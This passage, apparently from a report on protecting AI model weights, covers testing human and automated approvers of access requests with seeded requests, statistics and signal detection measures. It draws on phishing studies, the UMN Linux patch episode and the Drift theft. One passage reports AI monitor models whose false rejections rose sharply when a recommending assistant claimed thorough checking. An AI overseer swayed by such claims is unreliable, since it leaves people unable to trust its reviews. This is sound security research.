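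Double checks may work less well on real wards than in simulations, because nurses on the wards seldom check independently. Westbrook describes a 2021 study in which observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital's policy required independent double checks for nearly 70% of the doses. Nurses checked independently for 1% of those, and for 93% they shared information as they went, for instance by naming the drug that the second nurse was about to verify. The error rate was about the same with these checks (72 errors per 100 doses) as without them (71 per 100).

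This is weaker evidence against double-checking than it looks, since nurses skipped or cut short the required check for only 231 doses, and those may have been the simple ones. When a double check was optional and nurses chose to do one, errors were less common, at 29 per 100 doses against 37. They may have asked for help when they felt unsure, or the nurses who asked may have been the careful ones. Either way, the hospital's records would have looked excellent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, points out that a documented double check need not have been independent or attentive.

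### When a second checker slackens

Inspection experiments make the causes of loafing easier to identify because researchers can control what the second inspector knows about the first. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search blurry images for a rare letter E, which stood in for tumours in breast scans. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second member of a team but couldn't see their partner's marks.

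People who worked alone found 39.8% of the letters. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors, the teams had found 70.9%, more than the 64% expected from two people working alone if their misses were unrelated. Team members showed no sign of loafing. Each found slightly more letters than people working alone, though with about 20 people in each condition, the difference may have been luck. At the team members' own catch rates, unrelated misses would have given a combined total of about 73%, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

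In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw scripted marks that they believed a colleague had made. For most of the session, the marks were all correct. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Towards the end, the marks stopped appearing, and second inspectors found about three of the nine letters in that stretch, as did people working alone. So a reliable partner seems to have made second inspectors quicker than first inspectors without making them noticeably worse at finding letters than people working alone.

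A 2022 experiment found a clearer effect. Participants checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. Those who checked second, after an almost faultless partner, checked progressively less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone, although the teams still found more defects than individuals did. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain the difference between the experiments, which is a concern because approvers nearly always have other work.

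Reviewers can become less attentive without spending less time on the work. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot arm that appeared to have inspected them first. The robot marked every defect for three quarters of the session and then missed five. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about as long on each board and uncovered about as much of it. The researchers think that those who followed the robot kept looking but took in less of what they saw. An approver in that state would still open every document and spend a reasonable six minutes on the request, so an analyst could not detect the problem from the log.

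Loafing therefore seems to depend on how a company arranges its approvals. Knowing that someone else would also check did little harm in the image search, but apparently did more among junior nurses. Seeing the answer of a partner who is usually right is riskier, particularly for busy people. This strengthens the case for hiding the first approver's decision from the second.

### Testing a quorum

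A company has to test two approvers separately and together. It can't find out how well they work together by multiplying their individual miss rates, or tell from a joint result whether either of them is any good.

To test approvers individually, the tester should send each one the seeded request without showing them the other's decision. If a refusal normally closes a request, the tester has to keep the seeded one open to find out what the second approver would decide. In ordinary operation, closing refused requests also makes the second approver's job harder. If the first approver stops two thirds of the bad requests, they become about a third as common in the second approver's queue, and rare faults may be easier to miss.

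The group test sends a seeded request through the usual procedure and records only whether anyone catches it. Suppose that two approvers each catch 70% of seeded requests individually. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would catch 91%. If the pair catches only 75% of similar requests under the usual procedure, the second approver adds five points instead of 21, and the individual results help explain why. If both approvers missed mostly the same requests when deciding separately, the faults in those requests are hard to see, and a third approver with the same background would add little. If they missed different requests, they are probably relying on each other when they work together. Approvers may also make less effort in the individual test, since they may know that a second person has to consent. Comparing each approver's results with her results on requests that need only her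 approval can help reveal this.

The group test should include matched controls, because a second approver also adds wrongful refusals. Two people who each wrongly refuse 3% of proper requests will together block almost 6% if their mistakes are unrelated. In Cymek's first experiment, teams raised about twice as many false alarms as people working alone, and in the second, nearly three times as many.

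When any one of several people can approve a request, the lowest individual catch rate matters more than the average. Suppose that eight colleagues can each approve a request, and seven of them catch 90% of seeded requests while the eighth catches 20%. Their average is 81%, but a dishonest requester who can choose his approver will go to the eighth, so the catch rate that protects the weights is 20%.

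## How many test requests are needed and what the scores mean

The eight-colleague example assumes that the company knows each one's catch rate. A real company has to estimate it from a few tests, and luck can change the estimate a lot. An approver who catches 80% of bad requests in the long run has about a one in four chance of catching all of her first six.

### When approvers catch everything

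Treat each seeded request as a trial that the approvers miss with some unknown probability m. They catch one request with probability 1 − m, so if the trials are independent, they catch n in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that m is below some limit, the tester needs a run so long that approvers exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m)

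For a limit of 10%, the right-hand side is 28.4, so she needs 29 tests. The last column below repeats the calculation for a tester who allows one miss.

| To show that the miss rate is below | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

After n tests without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023), from the international standards body ASTM, covers the same problem for manufacturers when an inspector finds no defects in a batch.

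The tester has to fix the number of tests in advance. If she starts a new series of 29 whenever somebody misses a bad request, even approvers who miss 10% of bad requests will eventually pass. After 15 series, they are more likely than not to have had at least one with no misses.

She also has to decide what limit on the miss rate is low enough. The audit guide of the US housing department's inspector general, HUD OIG (2011), allows confidence levels of 90%, 95% or 99% and a tolerable exception rate of 5% to 10%. At 90% confidence and a 5% limit, 45 tests with no misses would be enough. But a limit that suits housing paperwork may be too lax for model weights, because approving one theft could be enough to lose everything. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 tests, which is more than many companies could plant in a year without overloading their approvers.

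### When approvers miss some

Suppose that approvers miss 3 of 20 seeded requests. The best single estimate of their miss rate is 15%, but quite different rates could easily have produced the same result. An exact 95% interval runs from a lower limit L to an upper limit U. If the true miss rate were U, approvers would have only a 2.5% chance of missing three or fewer. If it were L, they would have only a 2.5% chance of missing three or more:

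Σ (i = 0 to 3) C(20, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)²⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σ (i = 3 to 20) C(20, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)²⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Here C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 20 requests the approvers miss. A computer can solve these equations, and *Tables of Confidence Limits for Proportions* (Faust, 1990), a US Air Force reference, lists the answers as 3.2% and 37.9%. The catch rate could therefore be from about 62% to 97%. For the invented company from the first section, whose approvers missed 7 of 20, the range would be 41% to 85%.

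Auditors often care only about how bad a control might be, so they can put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. This lowers the upper limit for 3 misses in 20 to 34.4%, according to McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints a table from the American accountants' institute. Testers should report whether their limit is one-sided or two-sided.

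For 3 misses in 20 tests, the formula most people learn first, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives a range from −1% to 31%, but a miss rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this formula for small tests of AI models because it relies on having many independent results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared the alternatives and recommends the Wilson interval for small pass/fail samples, which here runs from 5% to 36%. The exact interval is a little wider because it is more conservative, which seems right for a security control. Both ranges are wide because there were only 20 tests. With 15 misses in 100, the exact interval would run from about 9% to 24%.

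Comparing two years is harder still. If approvers caught 13 of 20 planted requests last year and 17 of 20 this year, after a training course, the improvement is only weak evidence that the course worked. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would turn up about 27% of the time even if the approvers' underlying catch rate had not changed.

### Judging one approver

To judge one person, a company has only that person's tests. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how the reliability of a score changes when a test becomes k times as long:

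r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

The formula closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured at their airport, where about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. With 20 tests instead of 100, k is 0.2:

r₂ = (0.2 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.44 = 0.32

Only about a third of the variation in the scores would then reflect real differences between people. The rest would be luck, including who got the hard requests.

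Most approvers of weight requests would take many years to receive even 20 tests. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9%, an approver who sees 50 requests a year would need 14 years to receive 20 tests and 69 years to receive 100.

Discipline based on such evidence would often punish approvers for bad luck. If ten equally good approvers each miss 20% of bad requests in the long run, and each gets six tests, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them will miss three or more. That approver's manager would see a 50% miss rate, but the exact 95% confidence interval for three misses out of six is 12% to 88%.

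Individual scores are therefore weak grounds for discipline and are better used as a reason to talk to the approver about what she saw, and perhaps to test her more. Hofer and Schwaninger likewise advised airports to aggregate plenty of data before judging a screener, and to allow for how hard each planted image was to spot.

### Why repeated tests of the same people count for less

Pooling results from several approvers gets around the shortage of tests, but it has a catch of its own. Suppose that a company tests ten approvers six times each. An approver who misses one bad request is more likely than her colleagues to miss another, perhaps because she never opens the project record, so her sixth result partly repeats what the first five showed. The within-person correlation ρ measures how strongly results from the same person resemble each other. With t tests per person, the design effect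 is:

1 + (t − 1)·ρ

If ρ is 0.2, six tests per person give a design effect of 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tests, so these 60 tests are as informative as 30 independent ones. If approvers caught all 60, the company could claim a miss rate below roughly 10%, rather than the 5% it would get by ignoring the repetition. Testing 30 people twice each would be much better, because the design effect would fall to 1.2 and the 60 tests would be as informative as 50 independent ones.

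This correction matters when the company wants to generalise beyond the people it tested, such as to new staff or approvers in another office. If those ten people are its only approvers and it tests them all equally, it can estimate their current average without the correction.

A tester who sends six copies of each of ten requests learns about only ten faults. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 judgments from AI models on only 19 tasks, so they grouped the judgments by task in their statistical analysis instead of treating them all as independent.

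The correlation of 0.2 is an illustration, and it is much higher than the airport data suggest. A reliability of 0.7 from 100 tests implies a correlation of about 0.02 between any two results from the same screener. With that correlation, running six tests per person would reduce the company's information by only about a tenth.

A high correlation makes it harder to judge the organisation but easier to judge individuals, because it means that people really differ. With a correlation of 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 20 tests a reliability of 0.83. Airport screeners are a fairly uniform group who have all passed the same selection and training, but approvers might vary a lot more, since some may read everything and others nothing. A handful of tests can sometimes identify an extreme case. An approver who catches 90% of bad requests will catch at least four out of six about 98% of the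 time, while one who catches 20% will do so about 2% of the time. A company can't know in advance how much its approvers vary, so it should estimate the correlation from its own results before relying on either calculation.

### Telling ability from readiness to refuse

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls testing people on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake in psychology. A tester who sends matched controls along with the bad requests avoids it, and can measure an approver's ability to tell bad requests from good ones separately from her readiness to refuse.

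Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the approver some impression of how suspicious it is, and that she refuses if the impression is stronger than a threshold, called the criterion. Bad requests look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent and some good ones look odd. The measure d′ ("d prime") shows how well she can tell good requests from bad. It is the distance between the average impressions the two kinds give, in standard deviations. The measure c is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between those averages, and it is negative if she refuses readily and positive if she is reluctant to refuse.

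d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Most spreadsheets can calculate it. Here are three imaginary approvers, the first two with percentages that Wixted uses for a memory test:

| Approver | Refuses seeded requests | Refuses matched controls | d′ (approximate) | c (approximate) |
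|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Ben | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 50% | 2% | 2 | +1 |

All three approvers can tell good requests from bad equally well, even though Ana's catch rate is almost twice Cleo's. They differ only in how suspicious they must be before they refuse. Training Cleo to recognise bad requests would not address the problem, since she already finds many of them suspicious but approves them anyway, perhaps because colleagues complain when she refuses. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe the same confusion in factories, where inspectors find fewer faulty items as their working day goes on. This is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty rises, so remedies meant to sharpen their perception would fail.

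If a theft would be catastrophic and a wrongful refusal wastes an hour of an engineer's time, a company should want its approvers to refuse more readily than Ben does. But if they blocked half of all good requests, as Ana does, people would probably look for ways around them. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, after radiologists discovered that different thresholds explained some of their disagreements, they learned to flag anything doubtful on a first pass and judge the flagged images more strictly on a second. An approver could similarly hold any request that seems odd and refuse it only if the requester can't explain it.

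These measures assume that approvers' impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. A tester can't check this from approvals and refusals alone, but she could if approvers also rated their confidence. The formula also fails when either refusal rate is 0% or 100%. If an approver refuses none of 20 controls, the usual fix is to count half a refusal, or 2.5%, but with so few controls that guess can strongly affect the result. Pooling approvers' results can also give a misleading d′. Together, Ana and Cleo refuse 74% of seeded requests and 26% of controls, which gives a d′ of 1.3, although each has a d′ of 2.

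### What happens when AI recommends or reviews

Researchers have recently started to apply this theory to people who oversee AI systems. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study what makes people good at noticing an AI's errors and what makes them willing to report those errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and stresses that the overseer needs cues she can see in time. The role with an opaque name poses this problem for an approver. If the screen doesn't show the evidence, her d′ will be low however hard she tries.

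*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold, c, was lower by 0.19, or by 0.34 if the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same threshold as those who worked alone. Knowledge of the subject was associated with better d′ but not with a different threshold.

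Each person made only 20 judgments, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in d′, and word puzzles are very different from access requests. The experiment still gives a company that uses software to suggest roles a good reason to measure both d′ and how readily approvers say yes, because the software could change the second without changing approvers' overall accuracy.

Automated approvers need matched controls as well. Chen and colleagues had five AI models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see the evidence of the fault. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work. The models caught 99% to 100% of the planted errors regardless of the claim, but as the claims grew more detailed, one model's rate of wrongly rejecting good recommendations rose from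 58% to 96%. A test with only bad recommendations would have given that model an almost perfect score throughout. The effect was strongest in three models with publicly available weights, and two of Anthropic's models hardly changed. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described greatly reduced the false rejections, which suggests that clearer records would help automated approvers as well as human ones.

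### More tests or a realistic queue

The simplest way to get a narrower interval is to plant more bad requests, but this makes them less rare, and people tend to catch more of what they often see. Consider a company with 500 real weight requests a year:

| Seeded requests per year | Share of all requests | If approvers catch them all, the miss rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3% | 18% |
| 29 | 5% | 10% |
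| 59 | 11% | 5% |
| 299 | 37% | 1% |

The design in the last row would give precise scores, but they wouldn't reflect approvers' usual scrutiny, because approvers who expect every third request to be bad will behave very differently from those who expect almost none. Matched controls avoid this problem because they are proper requests, but they do add work.

Most companies would probably do better to keep the rate of test requests low and pool results over two or three years, as long as the staff, the rules and the approval screen don't change much in that time. The interval may be wide, but the company can see that uncertainty, while a high rate can inflate the catch rate without affecting the interval in any way the company would notice. To measure this effect, a company could seed one group of approvers at 3% and another at 10%, using the same requests, though with so few tests it would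 detect only a large difference.

The tester should also report the results separately for each grade of difficulty. Suppose that approvers get 20 requests of each grade:

| Grade | Caught | Catch rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Medium | 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| Hard | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |

The overall catch rate is 67%. If the tester had sent 40 easy requests and 10 of each other grade, the same approvers, catching the same share of each grade, would have scored 83%. A company could therefore improve its overall score every year by writing easier tests. Reporting each grade separately prevents this but widens the intervals, so a company with only 20 or 30 tests should probably use at most two grades. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, the odds of detecting an item of medium difficulty were about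 a third of those for an easy one, a large difference that an average would hide.

### Why a skilled attacker will do better than the tests

These intervals apply to requests like the ones in the test. An attacker can study how approvers work, choose the kind of fault they miss most often, and file his request late on a Friday, so his request is not a random draw from the tester's collection. If approvers catch 67% of bad requests overall but 30% of the hard ones, the 30% is the better guide to how they would do against him. Even that may be too high if he can write a harder request than the tester did.

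An attacker can try more than once. If approvers miss 10% of bad requests and a refusal has no further consequences, five independent attempts give him a 41% chance of getting at least one approved. Escalation can lower that chance considerably, because a security team that investigates the first refused request may stop him before the second. Testers should therefore record how many of the caught requests were escalated and how many were only refused.

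## How repeated testing changes approvers' behaviour

Approvers who are tested talk to each other, remember what caught them out and adjust to what they think the company wants. The calculations so far leave out these changes. The most similar large workplace programme is simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its own staff fake scam emails and counts how many people click the links.

### How approvers adapt

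Approvers pay more attention when they are tested repeatedly. Someone who misses a planted request in March will probably read April's requests more slowly. That is welcome, but the scores then measure how approvers work when they expect tests, and they might fall if the tests stopped. A company can find out by pausing the tests for a random half of its approvers for six months, then sending both halves the same planted requests. If the paused half do much worse, the good scores depend on continued testing. This hardly matters to a company that will never stop testing, but it matters a lot to one that tests heavily for a month before an audit and then stops.

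Approvers also learn what gives planted requests away, as Houston's analysts did with the neat handwriting, and their scores then rise without any improvement in how they handle real requests. Warnings have the same effect, because an approver who spots a planted request can tell colleagues, who can then refuse the same request without reading it. A catch rate that climbs from the first recipients to the last suggests that approvers are warning each other. The company can't sensibly forbid this, because it would want them to do the same in a real attack.

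Some approvers may relax once they have caught a planted request. If the company plants exactly one a month, an approver who catches it on the 3rd can stop scrutinizing requests until the next month. The tester can prevent this by giving every request the same small chance of being followed by a planted one, whatever came before. Catching one then doesn't help the approver predict when the next will come.

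Other approvers become too suspicious and refuse anything unusual. They catch more of the planted requests, but they also stop more engineers from getting on with their work.

### Fake scam emails at two large employers

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 randomly chosen employees of a large logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. Each received eight fake emails at random times, among their real ones. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a training page whenever they fell for a fake, for instance by typing in a password. The page explained the trick and offered optional exercises.

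The half with training clicked on 3,593 fake emails and the half without it on 3,087, so the training seems to have made people slightly more careless. One possible reason is that the page made them feel safe. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered seeing it agreed that it had, but this is weak evidence because only 151 of the 1,000 people asked gave complete answers. An approver could easily make a similar mistake if the only alarming request she sees all year turns out to be a test, because she may assume that later ones are tests too.

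*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a similar experiment on 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. The staff received fake phishing emails in eight separate months of 2023. If they clicked, about a fifth of them saw an ordinary error page and the rest saw one of four kinds of training. Trained staff failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average than untrained staff. Most of them hardly looked at the material, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

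Lain and colleagues found that training did a small amount of harm, while Ho and colleagues found a small benefit, so a company shouldn't expect approvers to improve much just from seeing a training page after a miss. These results don't rule out using planted tests for measurement, since both teams used fake emails to measure the training's effect.

In the hospital experiment, untrained staff who clicked on a link saw an error page, with no obvious sign that they had failed a test, while trained staff found out at once. The gap of 1.7 points therefore includes any extra alertness that came from being caught. That the gap is so small is mildly reassuring for a tester who worries that her tests will inflate the scores. However, staff at both organisations knew that their employer sent fake emails, and neither study had a comparison group that received none, so the programme as a whole may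 have had a larger effect that the studies could not measure. An approver who handles 20 requests a month may also remember a miss for much longer than somebody who gets 20 emails an hour.

### Why the difficulty of the test can swamp everything else

At the hospital system, the choice of email mattered far more than the training did. Here are the failure rates for four of the ten emails:

| Subject of the fake email | Staff without training | The four trained groups |
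|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 8.5% to 9.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Change to holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

If a security manager sent everyone the password email in January and the holiday email in June, the failure rate would rise about seventeenfold even if nobody's behaviour had changed. If she sent them in the opposite order, the rate would fall by 94%, and she could mistakenly attribute the drop to her new training course.

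Grading tests by difficulty helps, but a test's difficulty is hard to predict. Two of the hospital's emails were about staff benefits, yet about 8% of recipients fell for the one on choosing a benefits plan and 31% for the one on holidays. Two access requests that both require the approver to open the project record could differ just as much in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues could separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the emails because the hospital system assigned staff at random to four sequences of emails, and each sequence included both trained and untrained people. A company with few approvers can use a simpler design, giving half of them request A in spring and request B in autumn, and the other half the reverse. If the catch rate across both halves rises from spring to autumn, an easier request can't be the reason. A leak could still explain the rise, so the autumn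 versions should involve different projects and requesters but have the same kind of defect.

More than half of the hospital staff (56%) failed at least once over the eight months, compared with about 10% in the first month. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each email, about two thirds would have failed at least once over the eight months. So some people were more prone to fail than others, but a small group didn't account for most of the failures. A single round of tests will therefore miss many approvers who would eventually approve a bad request.

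### Testing people who never agreed to it

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the people who review changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. They sent in patches, or small code changes, that appeared to fix one bug but were meant to introduce another. Kernel developer Kees Cook (2021) listed five such patches, emailed under false identities, in a message to the kernel's mailing list.

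The test itself was muddled. The news site LWN, quoted in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, reported that one of the five patches was an ordinary fix mistakenly sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to contain a bug but was valid because the researchers had made an error. The other three contained real bugs, and the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected all three, though not always because of the planted bug. In LWN's *Comments on "Looking back at the UMN episode"* (2021), a reviewer wrote that the researchers had blamed him for missing a flaw that he insisted didn't exist.

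The researchers defended their secrecy in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They wrote that they had wanted to make Linux safer, and felt they couldn't ask the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then "be on the lookout" for the bad patches. They also said that no flawed patch had reached the code. According to CNX Software's *PhD students willfully committed known malicious changes to mainline Linux*, whose title overstates what happened, the researchers' safeguard was to point out the bug to the maintainers and send a correct patch. Nothing in this safeguard blocked a bad patch automatically, so it protected Linux users only if the researchers spoke up in time.

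The maintainers complained mainly about wasted time and broken trust. Willy Tarreau (2021), a kernel developer, reminded critics on the mailing list that people review patches "in the evening on their spare time". The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*, which still apply, explain that developers have agreed to receive contributions made in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones, which waste effort, damage morale and put users at risk.

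Most of the harm came eight months later. In April 2021, another member of the same research group submitted a poor patch that a new bug-finding tool had produced. It was an honest mistake, but the maintainers suspected a second experiment. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, banned the whole university from contributing. Slides from Kernel Recipes (2025), a conference for kernel developers, say that 95 developers then rechecked 435 of the university's earlier changes. They reversed 37 of them, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, and the kernel's rules now require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them.

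Three bad patches led almost a hundred people to reread years of mostly honest work, because they could no longer tell the group's mistakes from its tests. Similarly, if a company's testers plant too many bad requests under one engineer's name, her colleagues may start to distrust her real ones. Testers should therefore spread the planted requests among many volunteers' names.

Some researchers still make the Minnesota argument that asking users first would destroy an experiment's realism. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) uses it to defend an experiment that secretly inflated the popularity figures of open-source software to see whether more people would download it. To limit the harm, the researchers chose new, little-known projects and stopped after a fixed period. Their argument is stronger than Minnesota's because the experiment required no work from anyone, but the users still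 had no say.

### What approvers should know in advance

An employer can tell approvers that tests happen all year round without saying when or what they look like. A reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) pointed out that workplace phishing tests differ from the Minnesota experiment because somebody senior has approved them and staff have usually accepted terms that allow monitoring. An employer's approvers are also paid for the time they spend reviewing.

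The tests are still useful when staff have this kind of notice. Staff in both phishing studies had it, and many still clicked at least once, including 32% of those at the logistics company. Nobody knows how many more would have clicked without the notice. But approvers will eventually find out about the tests, so a score from approvers who know about them is probably more useful than one from approvers who don't.

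Consent to testing doesn't cover every possible test. The logistics company had planned another fake email, imitating a scam message sent in the chief executive's name, but cancelled it after it confused staff. A planted access request in the name of an approver's boss could cause similar trouble, and would also test obedience more than scrutiny.

The notice should also explain who will see individual results and what consequences they can have. The logistics company let only a few members of its security staff see the data and assured the researchers that it wouldn't use the results to assess performance. UC San Diego Health told staff that their results would not affect their employment. Removing names protects people well in a group of 14,000 but hardly at all in a team of eight approvers, where everybody knows who was on duty. A small company should therefore let only the tester see individual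 results and give managers the combined figures.

The phishing studies offer only limited guidance on employment law, which differs between countries. UC San Diego Health had its legal and compliance teams approve the work beforehand. Because of data protection concerns, the logistics company didn't record whether the passwords people typed into the fake websites were real. This may have inflated the failure count, because a suspicious employee who typed in a fake password counted as a victim.

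### Whether a miss should have consequences

One reason to test without blame is that people who expect a reprimand have a good reason to keep quiet about their mistakes. At the logistics company, 6% of the untrained staff who fell for a fake email reported it immediately afterwards. In a real attack, such a report could give the security team a chance to lock the account before the attacker used it. Fear may also lead approvers to warn each other about tests or refuse anything unfamiliar, which would distort the results and harm morale.

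A recorded miss can also be the tester's fault. During two early months at the hospital system, Microsoft's email software automatically followed some of the links in the fake messages, and the researchers had to remove those clicks from the data. This problem and the Minnesota case, where the supposed bug may not have been one, are good reasons to check every miss before telling anyone about it, let alone disciplining them.

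An approver who never reads requests is a danger to the company, even if they are treated kindly. Ho and colleagues describe a study in which staff who had failed at least five phishing tests in two years still failed more often than their colleagues after intensive training. In a later experiment by Lain's group, emails warning of consequences for future failures worked about as well as training. Ho and colleagues conclude that people mainly benefit from a reminder that the threat exists, although the warning about consequences may also have helped.

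The best compromise is probably for test results to affect the approver's role but not her job. If she keeps missing planted requests, and the log shows that she rarely opens the supporting records, the company can take her off the list of approvers without noting it in her employment file. It has to say so before the first test, because people who agreed to testing on the promise of no consequences would otherwise rightly feel cheated. However, many people find approving requests a chore, so losing the role may feel like a reward for carelessness.

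### Keeping the tests useful

Varying the kind of defect stops approvers from learning to check for only one. If the last four planted requests all came from the wrong person, a clever approver will check the requester's name and skip the rest of the request. The tester should choose the kind of defect at random each time, since approvers can learn a fixed rotation too.

Whoever runs the tests should retire a planted request as soon as anybody recognises it or talks about it, but should keep its results. Approvers are more likely to recognise some requests than others, so deleting the results could bias the catch rate in either direction. Test results should show the catch rate with and without the recognised requests. If the two figures differ a lot, something about the planted requests is giving them away.

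Matched controls can show that testing has only made approvers more suspicious. Suppose that after a year of tests, the catch rate has risen from 60% to 80%, but refusals of matched controls have also risen, from 3% to 15%. d′ has fallen slightly, from about 2.1 to 1.9. If approvers treat ordinary requests the same way, a company with 500 proper requests a year will wrongly refuse 75 of them instead of 15. The company should also track how long ordinary requests wait for a decision, since a nervous approver may put off a request that she doesn't dare to refuse.

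Planted tests can hide this problem, as the phishing figures show. Lain and colleagues report that 68% of the emails staff flagged as suspicious were malicious, but that figure includes the company's own fakes. Of the 7,191 other reported emails, about half were harmless and another third were spam, which leaves at most 18% that posed a real threat. The company could tolerate this because software sorted most of the reports, and only one or two a day needed a person. But a wrongly refused access request always takes up some of an engineer's time, so a company should calculate its false rejection rate without counting planted requests as correct refusals.

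Finally, approvers should get some credit for catching bad requests. At the logistics company, staff who received confirmation that they had reported a malicious email later reported more emails than others did. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the feedback, because the researchers grouped people who had reported only harmless emails with those who received no confirmation. Thanking people is still worth trying because it takes little effort. A company should thank an approver for any sensible question or well-explained refusal, even if the request turns out to be genuine, rather than reward only the discovery of tests, as Houston did.

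## Covert exercises against the people in an approval quorum

A seeded request shows whether an approver reads the requests she receives. It shows much less about how she would respond to a determined thief, because the engineer who files it has instructions not to argue for the access. In a covert exercise, the testers can argue, and they test the whole approval chain. Airports use both methods to test their screeners.

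### What a seeded request leaves untested

Thieves can build a back story long before they ask for anything. In autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm began meeting staff of Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the impostors attended conferences, helped fix minor problems and deposited over $1 million of their own money. Major changes at Drift needed signatures from two members of a five-person council. The impostors tricked two members into signing transactions that handed over control of the platform. On 1 April 2026, they took about $285 million.

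The signatures had no expiry date, and Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) reports that the council approved the transactions weeks before they took effect. The Record reported that the impostors may also have infected staff computers through shared code or a test version of an app, so it isn't clear how much their friendliness mattered. A seeded request from a colleague's account would not have tested whether staff could be befriended by impostors or infected in these ways.

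Seeded requests also arrive without pressure. An approver who catches most bad requests on a quiet morning may approve one when the caller outranks her and says a product launch depends on it. Routine tests should leave out this kind of pressure, but a company needs to test approvers under it occasionally because a thief will use it.

Later steps in the approval process can fail too. An approver may assume that somebody else has already checked the requester's identity, and the administrator who carries out her decision may assume that she checked everything. The approver's screen may also show false information, in which case careful reading won't help.

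### A licence for a company that existed only on paper

The main evidence on covert exercises comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Several of its tests concern radioactive materials, which are used in medicine and construction but could also be used in a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters them. Buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in most states, from a state regulator. The examiner who decides on the licence is an approver, and the seller who checks it before shipping does much the same job as the software that issues access after an approval.

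*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes how GAO investigators set up two bogus companies and sent almost identical licence applications to the NRC and a state regulator. Nine days later, an NRC examiner phoned to point out gaps in the application and explain how to fill them. For example, the company had to promise to bring its machines back to the office before moving them to a new construction site. It had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise anyway. The licence arrived about four weeks after they applied.

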